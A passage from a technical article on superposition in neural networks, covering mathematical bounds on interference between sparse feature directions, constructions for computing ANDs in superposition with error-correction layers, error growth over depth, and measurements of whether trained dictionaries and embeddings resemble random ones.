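Their simulations combined the standard basis with a cosine basis in up to 4,096 dimensions, with 1,000 random supports and sign patterns at each sparsity level. The results followed the predicted d/log m scaling with a constant of about 0.3, whereas the theorem gives 1/128, or 1/8 with Hoeffding's inequality. In 4,096 dimensions, a constant of 0.3 corresponds to about 136 active features out of 8,192.

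The theorem also covers untied readouts if each returns its own feature at full strength. Schnass and Vandergheynst derive the readouts with the smallest total squared overlap, which are the rescaled rows of the dictionary's pseudoinverse. For 256 random directions in 128 dimensions, these readouts cut the squared overlaps between different features by about half and recovered more supports. They would gain almost nothing in the running example, because the tied readouts nearly reach the Welch bound.

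For an arbitrary support, B² has to cover the worst possible set of k features. If the support is random too, the sum of squared overlaps is usually much smaller. Barg and colleagues prove that for a uniformly random support, every inactive feature has a sum of squared overlaps below β/ln(2m/δ), with probability above 1 − δ, if

μ⁴ ≤ (1 − a)²β²/(32k ln³(2m/δ)) and q ≤ aβ/(k ln(2m/δ))

for some β > 0 and some a between 0 and 1. Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality for the signs and a union bound gives an error of at most √(2β) on every inactive feature, except with probability 2δ. For an error of 1/2, we set β = 1/8. The condition on q then becomes d ≥ 8k ln(2m/δ)/a when q is 1/d, which is Vompa's width divided by a.

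The condition on μ is more demanding. With 20 active features among a million, δ = 0.01 and μ = 1/√d, both conditions hold once the width reaches about 20,000. The worst-case bound kμ requires only 1,600 dimensions for the same dictionary, if enough directions with that coherence exist. The statistical argument requires fewer dimensions than the worst-case bound once about 125 features are active. None of these random-sign bounds applies to features that are never negative.

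### What the bounds assume about active features

| Bound | Which features are active | Values of the active features |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, Bernstein and Chernoff | Independent, with any rates | Independent, between 0 and 1 |
| Average coherence | k features chosen uniformly | Arbitrary, but unrelated to which features are active |
| Statistical restricted isometry, for most supports | k features chosen uniformly | Arbitrary, even if chosen to suit the support |
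| Random signs, fixed support | Arbitrary | Arbitrary sizes with independent random signs |

Uniform and independent activation give similar results when the rates are equal. Tropp (2008), in *Norms of random submatrices and sparse approximation*, proves a version of the restricted isometry result in which each feature is active independently with the same probability.

Equal rates are a much stronger assumption, since some properties of text are far more common than others. The bounds on individual readouts already allow unequal rates, but the statistical isometry theorems above do not. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (2026) extends such theorems to unequal rates. It also allows large overlaps between features in the dictionary, as long as those features are not active together.

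Dependence between features is harder to handle. *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (2013) allows whole blocks of features to be active together, but still chooses the blocks at random. For a single readout, the variance gains a term

2g_ij g_il Cov(x_j, x_l)

for every pair of other features j and l, where Cov is the covariance. The term is positive when two features that tend to occur together overlap the readout with the same sign. Chebyshev's inequality still holds once V includes these terms, but the Bernstein and Chernoff bounds no longer follow, because their proofs multiply separate averages for each feature.

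## Interference that passes through nonlinear layers

The bounds so far limit the error in reading a feature out of one layer. A network then applies a nonlinear function to these readings and writes the results along the feature directions of the next layer, which also overlap. Errors from one layer become part of the next layer's input, where they can grow, cancel or disappear.

### Computing half a trillion ANDs

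In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of m input features. Each feature is 0 or 1, and at most k are active at once. One neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1) is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. With one neuron for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, a million features would need about half a trillion neurons.

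Their construction shares neurons between pairs. Each neuron receives each feature with probability p, always with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so its output is positive only when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of features i and j, we average the outputs of the neurons that receive both, of which there are about p²d. If N other active features also feed such a neuron, its output is

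- 1 + N when i and j are both active;
- N when one of them is active;
- N − 1, or 0 if N is 0, when neither is active.

The error is therefore never negative, and its terms cannot cancel. It is small because N averages at most kp, p is small, and averaging over many neurons keeps the error close to its mean. Hänni and colleagues set p = log² m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴ m neurons. For fixed k, a width of order log⁸ m/ε² then keeps every error below ε.

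Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor log⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Choosing p for a finite network, rather than for the limit of large m, gives much smaller widths. With 20 active features, p = 0.0115 and 1.3 million neurons, a Chernoff bound shows that all half a trillion errors stay below 1/2 with probability at least 99%, if we fix the input before drawing the connections. Extending this guarantee to every input that has at most 20 active features takes about 16 million neurons, because the union bound must then include all 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of active features.

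Hänni and colleagues obtain their uniform guarantees in the same way. The weights are random, and for each fixed input the failure probability falls faster than any power of 1/m. When k is fixed, the number of sparse inputs grows only as a power of m, so a union bound shows that some choice of weights works for all of them. This covers the AND layer, including the version whose inputs are in superposition. Their theorem for deep circuits lets k grow with m, so the inputs can become too numerous for the union bound, and it therefore allows failure on a negligible fraction of them. Shi and colleagues note that the proof of this theorem is only a sketch.

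### Inputs that are already in superposition

If the inputs are in superposition, the neurons can't receive the features directly. Hänni and colleagues multiply the connection weights by tied readouts, so each neuron receives the sum of the readings of its pm features. Most of these features are inactive, but their readings aren't exactly zero. With random directions, the sum of their errors is typically about √(pmk/d). Since p must be at least about 1/√d for every pair to share a neuron, the noise stays small only if m is below about d^(3/2) for fixed k. Up to logarithmic factors, this corresponds to a width of order m^(2/3), as in the paper's abstract, although the theorem itself gives √m.

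Dense random weights avoid this noise. A neuron with weight vector w receives ⟨w, h⟩ = Σ x_j ⟨w, a_j⟩, and only active features contribute to this sum. The readout for the AND of i and j adds the outputs of neurons where ⟨w, a_i⟩ and ⟨w, a_j⟩ have the same sign and subtracts the others. When both features are active, neurons with matching signs have larger outputs on average, so the result is positive. When either feature is inactive, a neuron's output does not depend on the sign of that feature's inner product with w, so the terms cancel on average. The remaining error is of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors, even if m is a large fixed power of d.

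These weights are an ordinary random initialisation, so a probe can find ANDs in a network that doesn't use them. The weights only make the ANDs readable. A later layer that uses particular ANDs must include their readouts in its own weights, which again adds errors from inactive features.

### Error-correction layers

Repeating the AND layer can make the errors grow exponentially with depth, so Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each one. The correction layer reads every feature and assigns it about √(d/k) randomly chosen neurons, each with a random sign. If the feature is present, it adds +1 or −1 to each of its neurons, depending on the sign. The layer then rounds every neuron's value to the nearest integer between −2 and 2. This rounding can be implemented with ReLUs as a staircase function that is flat within 1/3 of each integer, so errors smaller than 1/3 are removed.

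About m/√(dk) features share each neuron. The construction draws its random signs independently of the incoming errors, so errors of size ε in these features' readings partly cancel and add up to about ε√(m/√(dk)) rather than εm/√(dk). For fixed k, incoming errors are of order 1/√d, so the total stays below 1/3 as long as m is below order d^(3/2).

After rounding, the remaining error comes from active features that share neurons. On average, the other active features occupy about one of the √(d/k) neurons assigned to a given feature, so they change its reading by about √(k/d). This change doesn't depend on the size of the incoming error, as long as rounding removed that error.

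A network of depth 2L can imitate a circuit with L layers of m gates each by alternating AND layers with correction layers. The circuit must have at most k active values at every stage, and the required width is of order m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000, so even ignoring the logarithmic factors, 20 active features require a width of about 4 million. At this size, the construction uses fewer neurons than features only if fewer than ten features are active.

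Rounding also requires a clear gap between the readings of absent and present features. Hänni and colleagues give an example where a threshold separates the two perfectly but the gap can be arbitrarily small. In this example, no single ReLU layer can make the AND of two such features separable.

### Thresholding that removes the error

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) remove the error completely after each stage. In their simplest example, a network has to permute m features, of which at most two are active. It writes each feature as a random pattern of zeros and ones with about log m ones, and reads a feature by averaging over the neurons where its pattern is 1. Reading, permuting and writing are all linear, so one d × d matrix can do all three.

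Each neuron then receives its correct value plus the errors from about pm features, where p is now about (log m)/d. An inactive feature's reading averages about kp, so for fixed k the noise is of order p²m = m(log m)²/d². A width d of order √m log m keeps the noise below 1/4. A few ReLU steps then send values below 1/2 to 0 and values near 1 to 1. The next stage receives exactly the pattern that an error-free computation would produce, so any number of stages can follow.

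This code works at widths smaller than m^(2/3), even though its errors all have the same sign. Most pairs of features share no neurons, so their overlap is zero, while a few overlap by about 1/log m. The average squared overlap is still about 1/d, as the Welch bound requires, but the average overlap is only about (log m)/d. The sum over many inactive features therefore stays small without cancellation.

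Adler and Shavit compute n chosen ANDs with a width of order √n log n. If an input contributes to at most n^(1/4) outputs, their network sends both inputs of each AND to the same random set of neurons, where it adds them and subtracts 1. Inputs that contribute to more outputs need separate methods. The construction is exact, but it too assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the required width by a factor of order k·2^k·log m, which is more than 20 million for 20 active inputs.

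### Why computing costs more than storing

For fixed k, storing m features takes a width of only order log m. The feature directions can be random because they don't have to specify how the features relate to one another. In a layer that computes with the features, however, the weights must specify which features combine into which output.

Adler and Shavit turn this into a lower bound by counting. Suppose the same architecture must produce n given ANDs in whatever order they are required, with only the weights changing. There are n! orders, so for almost all of them the weights need at least log₂(n!) bits, which is of order n log n. For a million outputs this is 18.5 million bits. The bound still grows as n log n if the network makes mistakes on a fixed fraction, below one half, of a suitable set of inputs. It holds for any activation function.

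With square matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, the width must be at least of order √(n log n), which is close to what the construction uses. One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per weight could implement every ordering of at most about 12 million outputs. The bound applies to an architecture that must handle a family of tasks, so a particular task with a regular pattern may need far fewer bits. The bound is also consistent with the random layer that makes all pairwise ANDs readable, because the readouts there specify which AND is which.

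Noise is another reason that computing with features takes more resources than storing them. Interference in a stored feature comes only from the k active features, but a neuron with thousands of features as input also accumulates the errors in the inactive ones.

### Growth over many layers

Suppose that layer l adds an error η_l to a reading and passes earlier errors on unchanged. After L layers, the total error is

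η_1 + η_2 + … + η_L

If each term is at most η in absolute value, the total is at most Lη. If the terms are independent with mean zero and standard deviation η, their variances add, so the total has standard deviation η√L. If each layer removes any error below some threshold, and every new error stays below that threshold, the total never exceeds one layer's error.

Error grows as √L if each layer's new error has mean zero given all earlier layers, because the cross terms in the variance then vanish. This condition is weaker than independence. It holds if every layer uses a fresh random dictionary, even though the same features remain active.

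A trained network offers no such guarantee. If two layers represent the same active features along the same directions, the interference Σ g_ij x_j is the same both times, and the errors add in full. Transformers make this plausible because their layers read from and add to one shared vector. Even a weak correlation eventually matters. If every two layers have errors with correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

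η√(L + L(L − 1)ρ)

which grows in proportion to L once L is well above 1/ρ.

| Layers | Same error each time | Independent errors | Correlation 0.1 | Reset after every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 0.07 |

*Typical error in one reading, if each layer adds 0.07, the typical interference from 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions.*

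A guarantee for all million features fails after far fewer layers. The error bound is 0.43 after one layer and, if the errors are independent, 0.61 after two, which is already too large for a threshold at 0.5.

The calculation also assumes that layers don't amplify errors. If each layer multiplies the incoming error by a factor above 1, the error grows exponentially, and independence between layers doesn't prevent this.

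### Noise in circuits that share a network

*Circuits in Superposition 2* calculates this amplification for a large network of width d that contains many small networks, called circuits. There are T circuits, each with c neurons per layer, and at most k are active at once. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network, and any two circuit neurons share at most one of these neurons.

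In the first layer, active circuits leak into inactive ones and cause an error of order √(kc/d). The weights of inactive circuits are still present in the next layer, so errors from all T circuits can flow back into the active ones, multiplied by a factor of order √(Tc/d). Without suppression, errors would be multiplied by this factor at every layer, and the factor exceeds 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network.

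The construction relies on ReLUs to suppress them. As long as the noise is small, a neuron that serves only inactive circuits stays at zero and passes nothing on. The error in inactive circuits then stops accumulating, but each layer adds a new contribution to the active ones. At layer l, from the second onwards, their error is of order

(c/d)√((l − 1)kT)

The √(l − 1) factor depends on the contributions being uncorrelated, so the construction reshuffles which circuits share neurons at every layer. The errors are much larger if the same circuits keep sharing neurons, which became apparent only when one of the authors implemented the construction in code. An earlier post, *Circuits in Superposition*, miscalculated the error for several layers, and the noise in its construction grew too fast.

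Keeping every circuit accurate on every input limits T to order d²/(k²c²), up to logarithmic factors. This is an estimate rather than a theorem, because it assumes the errors are normally distributed and nearly independent across inputs.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the formulas on a network with hand-written weights. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own angle at every layer, but only if an on/off signal is 1. A step function made of two ReLUs removes errors below 0.25 from this signal. The main experiment put 557 four-neuron circuits into a network of width 1,000, so there were about 2.2 times as many circuit neurons as network neurons.

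The predictions were accurate while errors were small. Once errors in the on/off signals passed the threshold, they switched on neurons that should have stayed at zero, which let through more noise and switched on further neurons. The mean-square error therefore grew faster in the experiment than the formula's linear growth with depth. With one active circuit, all 557 circuits still did better than guessing the mean after two rotations. When three were active, a single rotation was enough for at least one circuit to do no better than guessing the mean.

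One of the authors says in the comments that the formulas work when T(c/d)² is below 0.004. For this network, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if each had its own neurons. If the same limit held at a width of 4,096, about 4,200 circuits would fit, four times as many as with separate neurons. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a construction with no noise, but it allows only one active circuit at a time.

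Most of these designs give each feature or circuit only a small share of the neurons. Small trained networks sometimes learn similar solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a network trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using 50 neurons. It computed only half the features when trained on squared error, but all 100, with five to seven neurons for each, when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. The learned solution therefore depends on the loss. These experiments have only one layer of computation, so they can't show whether networks learn to stop errors from accumulating.

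### Interference weights

When the features of two layers are in superposition, the connections between them are too. Multiplying the weights between the layers by the feature directions of one and the readouts of the other gives an effective weight for every pair of features. Some of these weights are part of the intended computation, while others, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights, arise because the directions overlap. In their network that copies its input, all weights between different features are interference weights.

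For networks with a less obvious purpose, Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the weight in the ideal circuit that the network approximates. The second is a weight whose removal doesn't increase the loss. Testing every weight by removing it is infeasible in large models, since a million features in each layer already give 10¹² effective weights.

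Olah and colleagues trained the copying network twice from different random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. This somewhat supports treating interference as random, but they had stopped training early, and the interference weights became more structured with longer training.

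Size alone doesn't identify interference weights. In a second toy model, which computes ReLU(Mx + v) for a sparse random matrix M, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would also remove part of the computation. Weighting each connection by its average effect on the output can substitute for removing weights one at a time and takes less compute. Olah and colleagues compare several such measures.

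It is an open question whether interference weights can be ignored. They affect the network's outputs, and one hypothesis is that they are a cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that produce wrong answers. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than the real weights do, but they aren't fully convinced. They suggest that the answer may determine whether anyone can analyse a whole model's computation, instead of explaining its behaviour one input at a time.

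## Do the directions in trained networks behave like random ones?

Training adjusts all the feature directions together, so they are neither independent nor uniformly distributed. The bounds for random dictionaries could still hold approximately if trained overlaps had similar sizes and signs to random ones. The bounds for fixed weights need only the largest overlap, the average squared overlap in each row of the overlap table, or the sum of each row, depending on the bound. Anyone with the weights can calculate these numbers after choosing which vectors to compare.

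### Which overlaps to measure

The obvious choice is to compare the feature directions with one another, but this can be badly misleading. Garg and colleagues construct a dictionary in which all the directions nearly coincide and linear readout still works. They start with unit vectors c_1, …, c_m that have low coherence, add two more vectors a* and b*, and set

a_i = c_i + λa*  and  b_i = c_i + λb*

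The construction is simplest when a* and b* are perpendicular to each other and to every c_i, which takes two extra dimensions. Then ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ = ⟨c_i, c_j⟩, so the readouts are exactly as accurate as tied readouts of the original vectors. But with λ = 3 and all vectors rescaled to length 1, any two feature directions overlap by about 0.9, as do any two readouts, while a feature's direction overlaps with its own readout by only 0.1. Garg and colleagues require only that a* and b* have small overlaps with the other vectors, which increases the interference bound by a factor of at most (1 + λ)², or 16 when λ = 3.

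This arrangement needs long vectors. Here the directions and readouts both have length √10, or about 3.2, and long readouts amplify noise in the activations. Garg and colleagues prove that limits on length rule out such extreme cases. If directions have length 1, readouts are no longer than 1 and every readout error is below 0.1, then the overlap between any two directions must be below about 0.55. This bound on the overlap falls to zero as the allowed error does.

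Researchers usually estimate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Its decoder contains the directions, and its encoder contains vectors that act as readouts. A feature's direction and readout often differ, which has caused confusion about which is the "true" feature. In Garg and colleagues' framework, a feature has both, so the relevant table compares encoder vectors with decoder directions.

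### Leverage

Borobia and colleagues avoid the choice by giving each feature its best linear readout, the one with the smallest total squared overlap that Schnass and Vandergheynst also used. For feature i, this readout b must satisfy ⟨b, a_i⟩ = 1. The squared overlaps with all m directions add up to bᵀAAᵀb. Minimising this under the constraint gives 1/h_i, where

h_i = a_iᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i

is the leverage of feature i. The feature's own overlap contributes 1 to the total, so the squared overlaps with the other features add up to at least 1/h_i − 1.

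Leverage lies between 0 and 1. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has leverage 1 and no interference. The leverages of the m features sum to d, so their average is c = d/m. In a large dictionary, most features have very little leverage.

Let R be the average squared overlap under these best readouts, divided by the Welch bound, the lowest value possible for any dictionary of that size. Then

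R = (d/(m(m − d))) · (Σ 1/h_i − m)

Since the leverages have a fixed sum, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are all equal, which gives R = 1. Rearranging the formula shows that the excess comes entirely from their spread:

R − 1 = (m/(m − d)) × the average of (h_i − c)²/(c h_i)

If half the features in a large dictionary have leverage 20% above the average and the other half 20% below it, R is about 1.04. Dividing by h_i gives low-leverage features the most weight.

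### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues calculated R for 24 sparse-autoencoder decoders and for 16 matrices from the MLP blocks of a small language model. An MLP block is the part of a transformer layer that contains its neurons, and each column of these matrices is the direction of one neuron's output. The 40 matrices come from five model families, with widths from 576 to 4,096 and between 4.5 and 85 directions per dimension. Borobia and colleagues rescaled every direction to length 1 and compared the results with those for random dictionaries of the same shapes.

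| Dictionary | R |
|---|---|
| Seven random dictionaries | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| All 40 released matrices | 1.0055–1.2018 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 17 | 1.2018 |
| Qwen3-8B, last layer sampled | 1.0178 |
| Pythia-160m, one layer, 5.3 directions per dimension | 1.0674 |
| Pythia-160m, same layer, 85.3 directions per dimension | 1.0734 |

Every released matrix had more interference than its random counterpart, but the excess is small for bounds that depend on the average squared overlap. The highest ratio, 1.2018, raises the root-mean-square interference by only about 10%, which would take it from 0.07 to 0.077 in the running example with 20 active features. The ratio depended far more on the layer than on the number of features.

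An average can hide features with much more interference. The dictionary for layer 17 of Qwen3-8B has 65,536 directions. If about 1,500 of them had a tenth of the average leverage and the rest shared the remaining leverage equally, R would be 1.2. Those 1,500 features would have roughly ten times the average squared interference, and no linear readout could reduce it.

Borobia and colleagues tested whether uneven leverage simply results from how sparse autoencoders are trained. They compared two sets of dictionaries released by the research group EleutherAI, one trained on the language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy of the model with random weights. Both sets used the same method, data and ten layers. R was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy, and at least 1.0105 at every layer of the trained model. The excess therefore comes mostly from what the model has learned, at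 least in SmolLM2-135M.

### When some feature must become undetectable

Leverage also limits how many features can be active before some feature becomes undetectable in the worst case. Suppose that a_i is a combination of the other directions, a_i = Σ z_j a_j, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. Moving the negative terms to the left gives

a_i + Σ |z_j| a_j, over negative z_j = Σ z_j a_j, over positive z_j

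The left side is the activation vector of an input with feature i, and the right side is that of an input without it. The two vectors are equal, so no decoder can tell these inputs apart. If features have to be 0 or 1 and the coefficients are fractional, each side is a weighted average of the activation vectors of valid inputs. A linear readout with a threshold still fails, because it would have to put every input in the left average above the threshold and every input in the right average below it, which is impossible because the averages are equal. The readout fails once k is at least both the sum of the positive coefficients and 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones.

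Low leverage makes a feature easy to imitate in this way. The combination with the smallest squares has Σ z_j² = h_i/(1 − h_i), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

Σ |z_j| ≤ √((m − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i))

The right-hand side is about √d for a feature of average leverage, and every dictionary has a feature with average leverage or less. So with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, some feature becomes undetectable by any threshold on a linear readout when at most 66 features are active, however the directions are arranged.

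Borobia and colleagues applied a bound of this kind to the feature with the lowest leverage in each released matrix. The bound guarantees failure at between 13 and 45 active features, depending on the matrix, which is 4 to 40 fewer than for a random dictionary of the same shape. It doesn't rule out failure with fewer active features, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that the random dictionary is still safe between the two thresholds. It also concerns the worst combination of active features, which may never occur in text.

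In small networks, a linear program for each feature gave the exact failure point. Networks with twice as many features as dimensions were trained on two losses and compared with random dictionaries.

| Width d | Random directions | Trained on the fourth power of the error | Trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.01 |
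| 400 | 8.9 | 10.5 | 1.07 |

*Average failure point of the worst feature. A value of 4.5 means that a threshold can detect every feature when up to four are active, but not when five are.*

Trained directions can be better or worse than random ones, depending on the loss. Training on the fourth power of the error improved on random directions in the worst case, although the relative advantage shrank from 42% at width 50 to 18% at width 400. Training on squared error did much worse than random directions in the worst case, because some features had such short vectors that combinations of the others could be mistaken for them. The average squared overlap in these networks was 19 to 32 times the Welch bound.

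### Why the average cannot rule out large overlaps

Some of the bounds need a limit on the largest overlap, but a ratio R near 1 gives almost no information about it. Borobia and colleagues give the example of repeated copies of an orthonormal basis, where R is exactly 1 even though every feature has a duplicate.

Small trained networks have produced arrangements almost as extreme. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to copy sparse features through a narrow layer. When the features were independent and equally important, their directions formed regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Different shapes often occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in the same shape.

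Opposite pairs have the lowest possible average squared overlap, but their largest overlap has size 1. In 4,096 dimensions, 8,192 features could form such pairs. With 20 of them active at random, a given feature's partner is active on only about one input in 410. The feature receives no interference on the other inputs. Random directions would produce a little interference on every input. The root-mean-square interference would be similar in both cases, but the exponential tail bounds would be far weaker for the pairs.

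Large networks probably don't use these shapes. An opposite pair holds two features per dimension and a pentagon holds two and a half, while the running example has 244 features per dimension. The shapes also change when some features are active more often than others. Elhage and colleagues found that if one feature of a pentagon is active more often, the others move away from it. If it is active rarely enough, the network drops it and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs. Correlations between features also distort the shapes. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

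### Token embeddings and output matrices

Some directions in a language model can be read directly from its weights, without estimation. The embedding matrix contains one vector for each token, and the output matrix contains the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) rescaled the token embeddings of dozens of open models to length 1 and measured the overlap between every pair within each model. Guha summarised each model by the mean overlap plus two standard deviations.

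The models fell into two groups. In one, this value was above 0.2, and the mean overlap was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in this group use the same matrix for input and output. The models in the other group were generally wider, with a value below 0.1 and overlaps clustered around zero.

Even the second group doesn't quite match random directions. If the mean is near zero, a value of 0.09 implies a typical overlap of 0.045, while random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have 0.016. The distributions are also centered slightly above zero and have a longer positive tail, which contains pairs of related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat". Some pairs exceed Guha's summary value. If the overlaps were normally distributed, about 2% would, or some 28 million pairs for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

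Token embeddings are also an imperfect substitute for features. Each position in a text holds only one token, so embeddings don't add up at the input the way active features do in later layers. Guha argues that features share the same space and probably face similar geometric limits, but presents this as a hypothesis.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that the average squared overlap in output matrices falls roughly as 1/d across four families of open models. Random directions follow this law, but so does any dictionary close to the Welch bound, so the result doesn't distinguish random directions from carefully arranged ones. In their small trained models, features that are active more often tend to get longer vectors, and these vectors have small overlaps with one another, close to the Welch bound, which suggests a systematic difference from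 random directions. This arrangement would reduce interference among the frequent features, which contribute most to the variance. But if feature frequencies fall steeply, the large overlaps of the weakly represented features dominate the error.

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that some pairs of features with unrelated meanings interfere in more than one model. This would rarely happen if each model's directions were independent random draws.

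### What the spectrum can detect

Random-matrix theory offers a test that uses the whole dictionary at once. For independent random directions, nearly all eigenvalues of AAᵀ lie between

(m/d)(1 − √(d/m))²  and  (m/d)(1 + √(d/m))²

In the running example, this range extends from 12% below the average eigenvalue to 13% above it. Eigenvalues far outside the range are evidence of structure. If the directions have unit length and tied readouts, an uneven spectrum also means more interference on average, as the proof of the Welch bound showed.

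The embeddings in Guha's first group must fail this test. The largest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix is at least the sum of the matrix's entries divided by m, which equals 1 + (m − 1) times the mean overlap. With 50,000 tokens and a mean overlap of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue is at least 5,000, while for the same number of random directions in 2,048 dimensions it would be about 35.

An eigenvalue this large comes from a component that the directions share. If features are never negative, 20 active features with a mean overlap of 0.1 would add an average offset of 2 to tied readouts, twice the largest signal, unless a bias removed it.

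Much of this structure need not affect untied readouts. Suppose we multiply every feature direction by an invertible matrix M and every readout by the transpose of M's inverse. All the overlaps between readouts and directions stay the same, but the dictionary's spectrum can change completely. Leverage doesn't change either, which is why R can be close to 1 for a dictionary with a very uneven spectrum. A tied readout may then have far more interference than we would predict from R. Conversely, if a dictionary consists of repeated copies of an orthonormal basis, all its eigenvalues are equal, so we can't detect the duplicates from the spectrum.

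### Features that line up with neurons

A random direction is no more likely to point along a single neuron than along any other direction. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a typical coordinate of a random unit vector has size 1/64, and the probability that a given coordinate exceeds 1/2 in size is below 10⁻²²². If features often line up with single neurons, their directions cannot be random in this sense.

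Several studies from 2026 found that neurons are much easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested. Cammarata estimates that, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

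Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B relies on its strongly active neurons. This model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. A later post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. The neuron layer is therefore less sparse in most of these models than the Qwen result suggested.

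Even if a neuron has one main function, other neurons may share it. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. A feature may therefore be spread over a group of neurons, but its direction would still be very different from a random one, which is spread across the whole layer.

Where features line up with separate neurons, they don't interfere in the neuron layer, because the neurons' axes are perpendicular. They can interfere at the next step. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the vector that all layers share, and these output vectors usually have to overlap.

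Borobia and colleagues' 16 MLP matrices contain these directions. In the last two layers, R was 1.0083 and 1.0240, so even neurons with clear functions can write along directions whose average squared overlap is close to that of random directions. Each ratio measures overlap within only one layer, while the shared vector receives the output of every layer.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output has roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. Overlaps between layers therefore matter, because layers may repeat the same interference, in which case errors grow in proportion to depth.

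### What the measurements leave out

All these measurements depend on estimated dictionaries, except those of embeddings, output matrices and neuron weights. A sparse autoencoder may contain dead entries, which are directions it never uses. These don't affect its output but still count in the calculation. Since the leverages add up to d, each dead direction reduces the total left for the others. Two autoencoders that behave identically can therefore have different values of R. Borobia and colleagues consider the widest dictionaries the most likely to contain dead entries.

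A dictionary can also miss features. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Missing features still interfere with the ones in the dictionary, but its table of overlaps leaves them out.

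The measurements also cover only some of the quantities that the bounds need.

| Quantity | Bounds that need it | Evidence from trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared overlap over the whole dictionary | Typical size of interference | At most 20% above the Welch bound in 40 matrices, with the best linear readouts |
| Average squared overlap for the worst feature | Chebyshev for every feature; the theorem of Barg and colleagues | Earlier guaranteed failure suggests that it is higher than in random dictionaries |
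| Largest overlap | Coherence bound kμ, Bernstein, most restricted isometry theorems | Not determined by leverage or by Guha's summary value |
| Sum of each feature's overlaps, with signs | Offset from features that are never negative | Positive on average for token embeddings; no figures for individual features |
| All the overlaps of a feature | Chernoff | Not determined by any of these averages |

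The missing numbers would be quick to calculate. A dictionary of 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions has about 2.1 billion pairs, and computing all their overlaps takes roughly nine trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. The signed sums take even less computation, because each is the inner product of a feature's readout with the sum of all the feature directions, minus the feature's overlap with its own readout.

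## Do active features behave like a random sparse set?

Interference depends on feature values as well as overlaps. The sharpest bounds for fixed weights assume that features activate independently and that their values stay between 0 and 1. Real inputs are unlikely to meet these conditions, since a text about football activates many sports features at once. How much this matters depends on whether features that activate together also overlap with the same readouts.

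### Variance without independence

Let g_i be the vector of readout i's overlaps with the other features, with a zero in position i, and let C be the m × m matrix of covariances between feature values. The interference is I_i = g_iᵀx, so

variance of I_i = g_iᵀ C g_i = Σ g_ij² Var(x_j) + Σ g_ij g_il Cov(x_j, x_l)

where the last sum runs over all j ≠ l. The formula holds for any distribution with finite variances. If the features are uncorrelated, only the first sum remains.

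Suppose 50 features each overlap readout i by 0.1. If all 50 are active together at value 1, the interference is 5, five times the largest possible signal. If the 50 terms had independent random signs, the interference would typically be 0.1 × √50, or about 0.7.

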